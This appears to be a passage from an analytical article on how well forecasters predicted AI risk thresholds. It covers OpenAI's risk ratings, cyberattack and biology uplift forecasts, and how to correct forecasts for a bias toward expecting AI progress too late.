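The 2025 AI Digest survey covered a different kind of threshold. Under its safety framework at the time, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise by the end of the year, and Epoch AI reports the median estimates.

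| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

All three ratings that could rise did. If the probabilities were well calibrated and the events independent, this would happen about 12% of the time, or up to 30% if the ratings tended to rise together. The forecasts' Brier score of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. But three events are weak evidence of bias, and they can't determine the size of a correction. When every event in a record has happened, the best-fitting log-odds shift is infinite, which would raise every future forecast to 100%.

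The biology forecast was the worst of the three, partly because of how OpenAI defined the high level. A model could qualify either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving novices with basic training meaningful help toward a known one. Many respondents argued that AI would struggle to develop a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also didn't expect AI to give novices meaningful help, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that part of the definition.

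Epoch AI adds that this fits the virology study, which it describes as finding that experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people. But that study compared an AI model's answers with those of virologists, and didn't measure whether the model helped anyone. The trial that did measure this found that forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help. These results are compatible because the survey question depended on the rating OpenAI gave its models, not on how novices performed in a laboratory.

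### Cyberattacks

The forecasts of AI's hacking ability that can be checked have been too low. The median Cybench forecast for 2025 was 20 points too low, and OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rose after respondents had given that only a 60% chance. Most of the newer forecasts concern attacks and the damage they do, which depend on much more than AI's ability.

One question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) drew 67 forecasters. It asked about significant disruption to critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. For the answer to be yes, a state had to use AI in an attack, the attack had to cause serious disruption, and someone had to attribute it to that state in time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI is good enough, a 50% chance that a state then uses it this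 way, a 40% chance that the attack succeeds and a 50% chance of attribution before the deadline. Her forecast is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 9%

Even if the forecaster has underestimated AI and it is certain to have the capability, her forecast rises only to 10%. Correcting for her bias on benchmarks makes little difference to the forecast, because most of her doubt is about what states will do and what investigators will find.

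A forecast is easier to correct when it separates the pace of AI progress from its consequences. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel and superforecasters about major harms from AI, often assuming specific scenarios of AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both groups thought a major harm event was more likely than not by 2050.

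Suppose a forecaster gives a fast-progress scenario a 20% chance, and thinks a particular harm has a 30% chance in that scenario and a 10% chance otherwise. Her overall forecast for the harm is 14%. If her record on benchmarks shows that she underestimates AI progress, she can raise the chance of fast progress to 40%, which brings the overall forecast to 18%. She doesn't change the 30% and 10%, because her benchmark errors provide no evidence about them.

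Other expectations are too vague to correct. In November 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Behind the Curtain* that AI's boosters and fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a way of life. This prediction has no number, deadline or definition of disruption, so nobody will be able to measure how far off it was.

### Scores, effects and decisions

"Threshold" can mean a test score, a measured effect on people, or a company's decision to take precautions. Forecasters can go wrong about each in a different way.

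| Threshold | Example | What can mislead a forecaster | Error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Matching the top virology team | Outdated knowledge of current models, unknown human score | More than five years too late |
| Measured effect on people | Novices completing three laboratory tasks | Novices' own skill, how well they use AI, small samples | 27% forecast, 5.2% actual |
| Company's decision | OpenAI's biology rating | Wording, incentives, how cautious the company is | 30% chance given to something that happened |

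The benchmark record applies most directly to scores. An effect on people usually comes later, after a lag in which models become more reliable and people learn to use them. When a forecaster predicts the effect's date by adding a lag to the score's date, her errors add up too:

error in the effect's date = error in the score's date + error in the lag

A positive error again means that the forecast was too late. Suppose she expects AI to reach a score in 2031 and to have the effect a year later, in 2032. AI reaches the score in 2025, six years early. If the lag turns out to be five years, the effect arrives in 2030. Her forecast was then two years too late, so the right λ was two sixths, or one third. Subtracting the full six years would have given 2026, four years too early. If the lag is ten years, the effect arrives in 2035, three years after she forecast. The right λ is then −0.5, and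 any correction toward an earlier date makes her forecast worse.

Nobody knows how long this lag is in biology. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on people's lack of laboratory experience as a barrier, because beginners can learn basic skills within weeks, even though expert judgment takes years. In Active Site's trial, only about 6% of beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks, which suggests that the basic skills are harder to learn than that. But they worked without supervision for about 156 hours each, and someone determined could spend much longer. In a discussion of the trial, METR (2026) also warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because many participants are slow to learn how to use the models well, and outside developers may need months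 to build tools that make a new model more useful.

A company can decide that a model is dangerous before the model has caused harm. According to METR, developers could until recently rule out some biological risks because AI did worse than experts on biology tests. That argument fails once AI beats the experts. Forecasters predicting when a developer will start treating its models as dangerous should therefore pay close attention to test scores and correct for their tendency to expect high scores too late. They also have to predict the company's choices, such as OpenAI's decision to drop its persuasion category a few months after the survey closed.

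Developers can rarely wait for a trial to show whether a model has a hazardous capability. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR therefore distinguishes when a company should start building safeguards from when it needs them to work reliably, and recommends starting before any trial shows a need.

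The median expert in the virology study put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce an influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI models' safeguards were protected against attempts to bypass them and orders for synthetic genetic material had to be screened. By these estimates, each year of delay in adopting both measures would add 0.85 percentage points of risk. Because this situation has never occurred, the experts' risk estimates may be as far off as the dates they predicted for AI capabilities.
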